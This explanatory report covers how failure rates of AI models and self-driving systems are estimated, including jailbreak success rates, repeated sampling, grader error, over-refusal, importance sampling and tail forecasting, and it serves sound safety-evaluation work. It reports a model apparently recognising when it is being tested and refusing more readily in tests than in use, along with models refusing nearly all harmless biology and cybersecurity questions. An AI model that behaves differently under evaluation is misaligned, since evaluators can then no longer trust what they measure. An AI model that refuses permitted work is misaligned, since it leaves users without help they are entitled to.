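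Anthropic sells one model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while approved organizations can apply for access to Mythos. A refusal rate measured on one for these subjects can't be applied to the other. A model's behaviour also depends on the system prompt, the standing text that an operator places before the user's messages. In the system card for the earlier Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports that some responses about suicide and self-harm had become worse, and that changes to the system prompt on claude.ai largely fixed the problem. A developer who uses the model without that text may get the worse responses.

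Comparing models from different companies requires giving them all the same test. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a jailbreak succeeds in one attempt. For requests about chemical weapons, that chance is 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini's figure for biological weapons is 6.2%. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, even by accident. This also means outsiders can't check how hard the items are or how many are variations on the same idea.

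When scores differ between two models' cards, the cause may be a change in snapshot or reasoning effort as well as a change in the model. In the card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that its figures for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those in earlier cards. The same card shows performance as a curve over levels of reasoning effort, because the same model can score differently at each level.

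### One greedy answer against 10,000 sampled ones

A test that takes one answer per prompt can miss failures that occur only once in thousands of answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how many requests have such failures. They gave five open models the 313 StrongREJECT requests without jailbreaks. For each request, they collected one greedy answer and 10,000 answers at temperature 1 from each model, over 15 million in all. An answer counted as harmful if the grader scored it 0.75 or higher.

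| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The greedy test hardly separates the last four models. A result of 1.6% means five requests out of 313, and 0.3% means one. The exact 95% intervals for Llama-3.1-8B (0.5% to 3.7%) and Olmo (0.01% to 1.8%) overlap. But after 10,000 answers per request, the two models are 56 percentage points apart.

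Angell and colleagues also report that the ranking changed, with Llama-3.1-8B giving harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first but to more after 1,000 samples per request. However, their table shows the two models tied on greedy answers, so the greedy test had not ranked one above the other. The order of the other three models stayed the same.

The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is a share of requests. It is not the chance that an answer is harmful. If every request had the same per-input failure probability *q*, then

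1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.74,

which gives *q* = 0.0135%, or one harmful answer in about 7,400. Requests differ, though, and the 74% alone leaves the rate per answer almost open. It requires at least one harmful answer for each of about 232 requests, which would be 0.007% of the 3.13 million answers. If those requests had produced nothing but harmful answers, the rate would be 74%.

The greedy results make the high end very unlikely, but they suggest that the failures are uneven. Suppose the five requests with a harmful greedy answer fail half the time at temperature 1, and the other 227 fail once each. The model would give about 25,000 harmful answers to those five and 227 to the rest. Removing the five would cut the average failure rate by 99%, but 227 of the remaining 308 requests, or 73.7%, would still have a harmful answer. The average matters to an operator estimating how many harmful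 answers to expect on a typical day, but the share of requests with a harmful answer matters more if users can ask again as often as they like.

The experiment changed both the number of answers and the temperature, so some of the difference between the columns may come from the switch away from greedy decoding. The five models are also small and freely available, and companies' larger models may have much lower rates. Repeating the experiment on every new model would take many samples, so Angell and colleagues also developed an estimator that needs far fewer.

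### Changing the seed and the temperature

Repeating a prompt even a few times can change the verdict on it. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a public dataset. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A seed is the number that starts the random draws, so a different seed normally gives a different answer. A grader labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

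Between 18% and 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, received more than one label. Even a prompt with 19 refusals and one partial answer counts, so these figures may make the models seem less consistent than they were. The least stable prompts were mostly requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics. For one such request, the model refused ten times, answered partially seven times and complied three times. The results therefore give little information about how stable refusals are for more dangerous requests.

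Stability is also different from caution, since a model that consistently answers a harmful request is stable too. Gemma 3 12B had the smallest share of prompts with changing labels, 18.4%, but it also refused least often, 78.5% of the time. Qwen3 8B refused 92.5% of the time, but its labels changed on 27.7% of prompts.

Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the share of prompts with changing labels from 9.5% to 19.6%. In theory the share at temperature 0 should be zero, since greedy decoding involves no random draws. Larsen suggests that small differences in how graphics processors round their calculations can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Despite the greater variation, full compliance was least common at temperature 1, at 3.0%, perhaps because the answers were less coherent.

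Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt. A single answer matched the majority label of all 20 answers in 92.4% of cases, and this rose to 95.0% with three answers and 97.8% with ten. But the majority label is a poor target for a safety test because it leaves out less common answers. In the copyright example it is "refuse", although the model complied fully in 15% of its answers. Taking more samples to find the majority label would make a tester more certain of "refuse" but would still leave those answers out of the result.

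Sampling one answer per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate across the prompt set, provided that the tester uses the same settings as the users. Some prompts will look safer than they are and others less safe, but these errors cancel out on average. The tester needs several answers per prompt to find out which prompts fail, or how often a particular prompt does.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) tests four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. A conventional test took three answers per prompt at temperature 0, and the stress test took 100. Every model failed at least once on more prompts in the stress test, partly because 97 more answers per prompt gave it more chances to fail. The two tests also used different scoring scales, so their results are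 not directly comparable.

The paper's more useful result comes from applying three definitions of failure to the same 9,000 answers from each of two models.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Harmful answers and other answers that should have been refusals | 19.5% | 1.7% |
| All of these and incoherent text | 19.5% | 7.8% |

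Gemma fails about 4 times as often as GPT-OSS under the first definition, 11 times under the second and 2.5 times under the third. Most of GPT-OSS's failures under the broadest definition are gibberish, which rarely helps anyone do harm. GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8, while the other models' rates changed little. Testing only at temperature 0 would have overstated how often GPT-OSS fails for users at temperature 0.8.

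All 9,000 answers come from the same 90 requests, so the evidence for a whole risk category is still only five requests.

### What the grader adds to the failure rate

Larsen had two graders, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, label the same answers. For two of the tested models, the refusal rate depended on the grader.

| Tested model | Refusal rate with Llama as grader | Refusal rate with Claude as grader |
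|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 90.8% | 81.3% |

Qwen's lead is 7.7 percentage points with one grader and 2.0 with the other. The graders agreed on 89.0% of the 35,040 answers from these two models (the paper's abstract gives 91.7%). Most of the answers they agreed on were clear refusals. Claude labelled 2,915 answers as full compliance and Llama labelled 1,955, but only 1,417 answers got that label from both. Llama labelled almost a third of Claude's 2,915 as refusals.

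Grader errors matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 0.2% of prompts, and the grader catches all of them but wrongly flags 1% of the safe answers. In 100,000 answers, there are 200 real failures and 99,800 safe answers, of which the grader flags 998. It records 1,198 failures, and 83% of them are false. The reported failure rate is 1.2%, about six times the true rate.

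These errors also hide differences between models. A second model with half as many real failures, 0.1%, would have a recorded rate of 1.1%, only about 8% lower than the first model's. A developer who had halved the real failure rate could easily mistake such a small drop for chance.

If testers know how often the grader errs, they can correct the figure. Let *r* be the recorded failure rate, *s* the share of real failures that the grader catches and *f* the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. Then *r* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*), so the true failure probability is

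*p* = (*r* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

In the example this gives (1.198% − 1%)/(100% − 1%) = 0.2%. Because *r* and *f* are almost equal, a small error in *f* changes *p* a lot. If people check 500 safe answers and find that the grader wrongly flagged five, the estimate of *f* is 1%, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 2.3%. Across that interval, *p* falls from about 0.9% to below zero.

Having people read every flagged answer is usually better. In the example, that means reading 1,198 answers instead of 100,000, and it removes the false failures. Finding the failures that the grader misses is harder. If the grader misses a quarter of them, 50 harmful answers remain among nearly 99,000 unflagged ones, or about one in 2,000. Someone who reads 500 of those at random has a 78% chance of finding none.

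The experiment with 10,000 answers per request is especially sensitive to false flags, because a single one is enough to count a request as having produced a harmful answer. If the grader wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 on average, a request with no harmful answers would have a 63% chance of being counted that way. Errors can't be that frequent across all models and requests, since only 17.9% of Olmo's requests had any flagged answers. If false flags were spread evenly, their rate on Olmo's answers could be at most about 2 in 100,000. The grader may still err more often on another model's style of answer, so it would be worth having people read the flagged answers for requests that have only one or two.

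### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses everything scores 100% on a set of harmful prompts. To detect this, testers also need prompts that the model should answer. In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues introduced XSTest, which made over-refusal a standard measurement. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Llama 2, which Meta released that year, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts.

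Developers now commonly test for both answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, and reducing one error can increase the other. Anthropic reports that in cyber-related coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more harmless ones. The results for malicious requests alone would show the improvement but not the increase in harmless requests refused.

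The share of refusals that are mistaken depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a model refuses 99% of harmful requests and 0.2% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it refuses 990 harmful ones and 1,998 harmless ones. About two thirds of its refusals are therefore mistaken, although both error rates look small.

Claude Fable 5 shows how much over-refusal varies with the test distribution. When Anthropic released the model in June 2026, it said the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests but were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Outside testers saw much higher rates. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful tasks, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Fable 5 also refused about 35% of the long tasks that make up Agents'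 Last Exam.

All three figures can be right. If the safeguards stop nearly every question about two subjects and few others, the average over all sessions mostly reflects how often users bring up those subjects. A biologist could find the model almost unusable for work while most other users never notice the safeguards. The session figure also counts requests that the safeguards were right to stop, so it isn't a rate of over-refusal.

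What counts as a refusal was also unclear, because when Fable 5's safeguards stop a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user may still get help. Vals AI therefore published two sets of scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false positives. The model still blocked requests in areas such as virology and toxicology. The 85% counts all lifted blocks, whether or not they were mistakes, so someone would have to label the requests to find out how many had been blocked by mistake.

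### People who change their requests

A refusal rate on a fixed set is an average over prompts chosen in advance. A person who wants a harmful answer doesn't draw prompts at random from that set. They can keep trying after a refusal and use each answer to decide what to try next. Whether they succeed depends on the weakest point they can find, not on the average prompt. A model may refuse 99.9% of a test set and still always answer one kind of request that the set doesn't include.

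Repeated attempts raise the chance of success even if the person learns nothing from earlier ones. If each attempt on Gemini 4 Neon had an independent 5.7% chance of success, as in Gray Swan's test of chemical misuse, ten attempts would succeed at least once 44% of the time. For GPT-6.2 Astra, at 1.4% per attempt, they would do so 13% of the time. Real attempts are not independent. Further attempts add little if the model has a robust defence against everything the person knows how to try, but later attempts succeed more often than the first if the person learns something useful from each refusal.

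Angell and colleagues found that small changes to the wording of a request, even with no adversarial purpose, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A figure for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to another, and a determined person can try many wordings.

A model can also improve on a fixed set of prompts without becoming equally safe on others. If developers repeatedly test it on the same prompts and train it to fix the failures, the prompts gradually become part of its training. Keeping the prompts private, as Gray Swan does, prevents this but doesn't make the test adaptive. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, so it may refuse more readily in tests than in use.

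Some tests come closer to what a determined person does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for static jailbreaks, which are fixed in advance, and for jailbreaks that take several turns of conversation. Gray Swan takes its attacks from public competitions in which people try to break models. These attacks are more realistic than prompts written just for a test, but once Gray Swan puts them in a benchmark, they no longer change in response to the model's defences.

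The most direct test is red teaming, in which skilled people attack the current system and adapt as they go. One success proves that a weakness exists, but a lack of success is harder to interpret. If a team fails in 100 attempts, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of about 3% on the chance that its next attempt succeeds, but only if the attempts are independent and the team doesn't improve. The bound doesn't apply to a different team with more time or a new idea. Once one person finds a request that works, others can copy it, so their chance of success no longer depends on their own skill.

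## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a sample

A test without failures only puts a ceiling on the failure probability. To estimate the probability itself, testers need failures to count, and rare failures take a long time to collect. In *n* independent runs, the standard error of the observed failure rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is close to √(*p*/*n*) when *p* is small. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, work out what this means for a model that is right 99.999% of the time and so fails once in 100,000 runs. For a standard error *ε* of one in a million, a tenth of the failure probability, the test needs

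*n* ≈ *p*/*ε*² = 10⁻⁵/(10⁻⁶)² = 10⁷ runs.

If a system fails about once in 100,000 runs, ten million runs would contain about 100 failures and, at one second per run, take one machine 116 days. Estimating a small failure rate with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100 failures, so a system that is ten times as safe needs a test ten times as long.

### Making failures common on purpose

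Importance sampling reweights runs the same way as the correction for a different mix of inputs, but the tester chooses the test mix to make failures common. Each failed run gets the weight *U(x)*/*D(x)*, its input's share in use divided by that input's share in the test. Statisticians call *D* the proposal distribution and the weight the likelihood ratio.

Suppose that a car meets ice on one trip in 1,000, crashes on 1% of icy trips and never crashes otherwise. Its failure probability is 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. In a simulator, the tester can put ice on every road. Icy trips then make up all of the test but only 0.1% of real use, so each has a weight of 0.001. About 100 of 10,000 simulated trips end in a crash, and the estimate is

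100 × 0.001/10,000 = 10⁻⁵.

The standard error is about 10%, as it was with ten million ordinary trips, but the test took only a thousandth as many runs.

### Failures that the proposal leaves out

Suppose that low sun also blinds the car's camera on 1% of trips, and that the car crashes on one in 500 of those. This adds two crashes per 100,000 trips, so the true failure probability is three in 100,000. A simulator with ice on every road and no low sun still gives one in 100,000, with a standard error of 10%. More runs would shrink the standard error but not correct the estimate, because weights can't account for conditions that the simulator never includes.

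Simulating low sun only rarely does not solve the problem. If one simulated trip in 100,000 has low sun, each such trip has a weight of 0.01/0.00001, or 1,000. A test of 10,000 trips has only a one-in-5,000 chance of including a crash caused by the sun. Almost every test will give about a third of the true failure probability, and the rare exception will give about 10%, more than 3,000 times the true value. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many tests is correct, but a tester who runs one test will nearly always get a figure that is too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem under-coverage.

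A common precaution, defensive sampling, is to draw some of the inputs from the ordinary mix. If half of 20,000 simulated trips are ordinary ones, no weight can exceed 2, so a single unexpected crash can't produce an absurd estimate. But the 10,000 ordinary trips have only an 18% chance of including a crash caused by the sun. If they include none, the tester can conclude from the zero-failure bound only that untargeted kinds of crash happen on fewer than 0.03% of trips, which is 30 times the estimate for ice. Lowering that bound to one in 100,000 would take 300,000 ordinary trips. Importance sampling thus greatly reduces the number of trips needed to measure a known kind of failure, but not the number needed to rule out unknown kinds.

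### The cross-entropy method

The ideal proposal draws each input as often as it occurs among failures. If *q(x)* is the per-input failure probability, this means

*D**(x) = *U(x)* · *q(x)*/*p*.

Nobody can write this distribution down in advance, because it depends on *p*, which is unknown. The cross-entropy method approximates it in rounds, starting from the ordinary mix. Kim and colleagues apply the method to school maths problems with blanks for names and numbers. In one problem, someone juggles a number of balls. Half of the balls are golf balls, and some fraction of the golf balls are blue.

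In each round, the tester fills in the blanks at random, runs the model and keeps the problems the model got wrong. The tester then weights each failure by its likelihood ratio and calculates, for each blank, the weighted share of failures with each value. These shares become the target for the next round. If the tester treats the blanks as independent, this target is the closest available to the ideal proposal, as measured by cross-entropy.

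Suppose that the fraction of blue balls has ten equally common values and that one of them accounts for 80% of the failures. Raising that value's share of the test straight to 80% would be risky after a round with few failures, so Kim and colleagues move it only a tenth of the remaining distance each round. The share rises from 10% to 17% after one round, about 23% after two, and about 56% after ten. Once the value makes up 17% of the test, it accounts for about 88% of the raw failures, so without the weights it would gradually crowd out the other values.

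The tester learns nothing from a round without failures. If the failure probability is one in 100,000, a first round of 500 problems has a 99.5% chance of producing none. The method therefore works only if failures are not too rare at the start, or if the tester can measure how close a safe run came to failing.

### Approaching a crash in stages

Driving and robotics usually offer such a measure, for example the smallest distance between a car and an obstacle. Testers can then set a series of thresholds, estimate the chance that a run passes each one after passing the one before, and multiply these chances. If a tenth of runs pass the first of five thresholds, a tenth of those pass the second, and so on, and passing the last one means a crash, the failure probability is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Engineers call this subset simulation or multilevel splitting. To get runs beyond a threshold,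 the sampler takes a run that has already passed it, changes it slightly, and keeps the new version only if it also passes.

With 1,000 independent runs per stage, or 5,000 in all, the standard error would be about 21% of the failure probability. Plain sampling would need about 2.2 million runs for the same precision. In practice the saving is smaller, because runs that descend from one another are correlated.

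In 2020, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues replaced the hard thresholds with gradual ones and used the slope of the safety score to steer the search towards failures (*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*). On each task, they gave every method the same number of simulations, between 50,000 and 100,000, and compared its estimates with results from up to 50 million plain runs. The errors below are root-mean-square errors over ten trials, as a percentage of the true failure probability.

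| Simulated system | Failures per 100,000 runs | Plain sampling | Multilevel splitting | Sinha and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 1.6 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| First rocket design | 2.3 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Second rocket design | 24 | 29% | 12% | 9% |

Multilevel splitting was much better than plain sampling for the rockets, which had to land in gusty wind, but worse for MountainCar. The failures in MountainCar occupied an irregular region that was hard to explore by making small changes to a run.

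A formal proof showed that the MountainCar controller would reach its target score from every starting position in a given range if the car started at rest. Sinha and colleagues added a small random starting speed, which the proof did not cover, and the controller failed 1.6 times in 100,000 runs. They also compared two racing programs with nearly identical average scores, 903 and 899, and found that the first had a disastrous race about 2.5 times in 100,000, while the second had one about 0.95 times in 100,000.

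Three years later, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues) applied importance sampling to traffic. The simulated vehicles around the test car drove normally most of the time, but at selected moments one of them might make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. A trained neural network set the probability of the manoeuvre. On 400-metre highway drives, the crash rate rose from about 1.6 in ten million to 3.2 in a thousand, a factor of about 20,000. Weighting each crash by its likelihood ratio gave a rate that agreed with the one from normal traffic. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 91,000 drives on average instead of 190 million.

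They then put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. Reaching the same precision took 156 drives on the highway track and 117 on the urban one. With normal traffic, it would have taken more than 20 million on each.

When Feng and colleagues trained the traffic on data from its own changing behaviour, crashes became more frequent during training, but the finished test underestimated the crash rate. They avoided this by collecting the training data with a fixed policy, though a tester who looked only at the number of crashes would have preferred the version that underestimated the crash rate.

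The estimate also depends on the model of normal driving. Feng and colleagues varied the other vehicles and the road layout but not, for example, the weather. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, crashes from cut-ins will be about twice as common as estimated, and more simulated drives can't reveal the error. Sinha and colleagues likewise assume the distribution of conditions is known.

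In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test driving systems, practitioners reported that they already use techniques like subset simulation, and that the main limitation is the large number of variables in a traffic scene. The usual error bars rely on a normal approximation, which can fail badly if a few runs have very large weights. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with guarantees for a finite number of samples and applies it to the failure probability of a robot's set of start states.

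### A crash found and a crash rate

Many tools search for failures without estimating how often they occur. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports the first use of two learned search methods, adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based failure sampling, on a commercial self-driving truck system. In simulation, these methods found failures where plain sampling had found none. The researchers then looked for patterns of sensor noise shared by the failures, so that engineers could reproduce them in other driving scenarios.

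Searching for failures in simulation helps with repairing the truck, but the number found is a poor guide to how often trucks will fail on the road. One failure might require sensor errors that occur together once in a thousand trips, and another might require a combination that no truck will ever meet. Finding twenty failures in 1,000 simulations does not imply a 2% failure rate, because the search was looking for failures. Estimating the rate requires the probability of each run under both the search and ordinary use, and the search must also have had a chance of reaching every important kind of failure.

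Yang and colleagues likewise point out that red teaming can find a language model's failures but does not measure how often they occur.

### Maths problems with one bad number

For language models, testers can change the mix of prompts, as Kim and colleagues do, or keep the prompt fixed and change how they sample the answers. Changing the mix of prompts helps only if failures are concentrated in a few of them. Kim and colleagues found such concentration when they gave three small models about 100,000 versions of each problem template. On the juggling problem, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came from versions with a blue-ball fraction of 2/7. Single values accounted for 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures on another template and 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's on a third.

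The cross-entropy method estimated a failure rate with up to 156 times fewer runs than plain sampling, but a reduction that large was exceptional. The median reduction was 4.6-fold across the 17 combinations of model and template with results at the largest number of votes, when a tenth of the final sample came from the ordinary mix. One of these combinations showed no reduction.

Each run in this experiment is a majority vote among several answers to the same problem, and the saving depends on how many answers are in the vote. For Gemini, on the template with the largest saving, the method cut the number of runs by a factor of 1.06 with four answers per vote, 2.75 with eight and 156 with 16. Voting removes most random slips and leaves the problems that the model consistently gets wrong, which are easier to target. Random slips still count when a user gets a single answer, and Kim and colleagues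 expect the method to be less effective there.

The savings make it practical to compare models that all look nearly perfect. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.0254% of the time and Qwen 0.0614%, so Qwen failed 2.4 times as often, though both were right more than 99.9% of the time. Both failure rates are still far above 0.001%, the rate implied by the "five nines" in the paper's title. Where a model made no mistakes in a million draws, the cross-entropy method had no failures to learn from, and Kim and colleagues could give only the exact upper bound, 0.00053%.

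Maths problems also have known answers, so these estimates avoid the grader errors that can outnumber real failures in a safety test.

### Rare answers to a single prompt

Angell and colleagues, whose experiment with 10,000 answers per request showed how often single-answer tests miss failures, developed an estimator that needs fewer answers. They draw the answers from a less safe variant of the model, in which harmful answers are common, and weight each harmful answer by

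(its probability under the original model)/(its probability under the variant).

The average of these weights, with safe answers counting as zero, estimates the original model's failure probability on that prompt. The variant must be able to give any answer that the original model could give.

The weights can vary enormously, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the original model gives each of 100 tokens a probability 5% lower than the variant does, the weight is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006; if 5% higher, it is about 131. A variant that produces more harmful answers can therefore give a worse estimate if its wording differs too much from the original model's. Angell and colleagues use a form of the cross-entropy method to choose a variant that balances producing harmful answers against staying close to the original model's wording, and they mix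 in the original model's own probabilities as a precaution.

With 500 answers, the method can reportedly estimate failure probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, plain sampling of 500 answers would have a 95% chance of producing no harmful answer. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling.

The evidence is weaker at the low end of this range. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 plain answers per request. If a request's probability of a harmful answer is one in 10,000, that sample would contain one harmful answer on average, and none 37% of the time. They excluded requests whose samples contained no harmful answers from the comparison. At one in 1,000, the sample would contain about ten, which is enough for a rough check. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial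 models.

Yang and colleagues tested a similar idea on more than 300 much rarer events, such as the appearance of particular tokens, whose probabilities they could establish independently. Some of these probabilities were as low as one in a billion. For one group of events with probabilities below one in ten million, their estimator was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even after they counted the computation used to train the proposal. Setting up Angell and colleagues' method requires some examples of the failure, which may be too rare to collect. Yang and colleagues instead train the proposal with a smoother signal that rewards progress towards the event before it has ever occurred.

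They measure the estimator's error by the limit that 95% of repeated tests stay within, because an average error can look small until a test includes one of the rare, enormous weights. With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 128 samples per estimate, this error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16, for events below one in ten million. The estimates are therefore too coarse to compare two similar models, but they can easily distinguish a probability of one in 100 million from one in 100,000. The larger of their two models has about 2.6 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest current systems.

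Text has no obvious counterpart to the distance between a car and an obstacle, so it is harder to approach a failure in stages. *SCARCE* (2026) learns a substitute from the internal activations of Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and applies subset simulation to jailbreaks. It estimates the probability of a safety violation per turn of conversation, assuming a fixed share of users are adversarial. If nearly all violations come from those users, doubling the assumed share nearly doubles the estimate, so the share needs as much evidence as the model's behaviour does.

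Testers can also blend a less safe variant's token probabilities with the original model's, measure the failure rate at blends where failures are common, and extrapolate to the original model alone. If the rate is 10% with 40% of the variant, 1% with 30% and 0.1% with 20%, a straight line on a logarithmic scale gives 0.001% for the original model. No theorem guarantees that the line stays straight. If the original model fails mainly in a way that the variant rarely does, the extrapolation will miss those failures and underestimate the rate.

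### Forecasting the worst of 90,000 prompts

Researchers can also extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a much larger one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses a small test to forecast the highest failure probability of any single prompt among the *n* prompts a model will receive in use. Even if no test prompt produced a harmful answer, some were more likely to produce one than others, and the way the highest probabilities grow with the number of prompts may indicate how high they would be in a larger set.

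They convert each prompt's failure probability *q* into a score,

*ψ* = −ln(−ln *q*),

which rises as *q* rises. They then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line,

ln(share of prompts with a score above *ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*.

The forecast for a deployment of *n* prompts comes from setting the share to 1/*n*, solving for *ψ*, and converting *ψ* back into a probability. In the example below, the line passes through the first two rows, and the last two rows are forecasts.

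| Number of prompts | Highest failure probability expected |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

Written as powers of ten, these probabilities have exponents of −6, −4, −2.67 and −1.78. Each exponent is two thirds of the one before, as a straight line in *ψ* implies.

Extreme value theory gives the reason to expect such a line. It describes the largest of many values, much as the central limit theorem describes their average. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the suitably rescaled maximum approaches one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which the line is straight far enough into the tail. The theory does not establish that a particular set of prompts belongs to that family, or that the ten highest scores out of a few hundred are far enough into the tail.

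The tests of these forecasts used requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances, with four Anthropic models. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the results of a simulated deployment with 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can make a model look ready for release when it isn't.

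The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Errors shrank as the tests grew, but a forecast from ten points will always be sensitive to which prompts are in the test.

Most of these experiments also measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and counted those that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would produce such answers more than half the time. Angell and colleagues suggest that their estimator could replace the probability of a specific sentence, since it covers all the answers that a grader would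 call harmful.

The largest jump that Jones and colleagues tested for the worst prompt was from 100 prompts to 90,000, about three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would extend the line by six orders of magnitude.

### Prompts from a different source

The forecast assumes that the test prompts and the prompts in use come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but did not test what happens when it fails. Even a small group of new prompts can violate it. Suppose the model in the table receives 10,000 prompts in use, and 1% of them use a new trick that works 10% of the time. The line forecasts that the worst prompt will succeed about once in 460 attempts, but about 100 of the prompts will each succeed once in ten.

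If the trick had been equally common in the test, about ten of the 1,000 test prompts would have used it, and the ten highest scores would have been very different. A good fit does not rule out this problem, because the test prompts can lie perfectly on a line even though they come from the wrong source.

Ordinary changes in wording can greatly change the probability of failure. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated failure probability rose from about 1.4 in 10 million for the original to 1.4 in 1,000 for the worst rewrite. The lower figure is uncertain, because importance sampling also gives an estimate near zero when the proposal misses the main kind of failure. But plain sampling confirmed the general pattern. In 100 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of a set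 of original requests and to 61% of their worst rewrites.

Angell and colleagues made a forecast of their own from these rewrites. Let *F(τ)* be the share of test prompts whose estimated failure probability is at most *τ*. The chance that at least one of *n* new prompts exceeds *τ* is then

1 − *F(τ)*ⁿ.

They put 30% of the rewrites in a test set and treated the other 70% as the deployment, and the forecasts were accurate. But the split was random, so the two sets were similar by design. With 25 rewrites per request, almost every request had some in both sets, so the result supports forecasts for new wordings of familiar requests but provides little evidence about new requests. The formula also can't forecast a failure probability above the highest one in the test, because *F(τ)* is already 1 there. Jones and colleagues' line can forecast higher probabilities, but this requires assuming the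 line's shape.

Prompts from a limited release would match real use better than prompts written for a test, though adversaries can still change their approach once they see how the model responds. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast as new prompts arrive during deployment. This would catch gradual changes in what users ask, but a new attack could cause harm before it appears in the data.

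## Disengagement reports from California road tests

On a public road, the other drivers, the weather and the roadworks are real, so the results don't depend on how accurately a simulator models them. But companies that test unfinished cars in traffic use a safety driver, who takes over to prevent the failures that a tester would want to count. From 2014 to 2026, California required these companies to report the takeovers to its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

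### What companies had to report

The California Code of Regulations, under *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defined a disengagement as "a deactivation of the autonomous mode" when a failure of the technology was detected or when "the safe operation of the vehicle" required the test driver to take control immediately. For a car with nobody at the wheel, a deactivation counted if the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required it.

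Each company filed one report a year, covering December to November. For every disengagement, the report gave the type of road, the circumstances, and whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had ended autonomous mode. It also listed how many miles each car had driven autonomously each month, so anyone could calculate the miles driven per disengagement.

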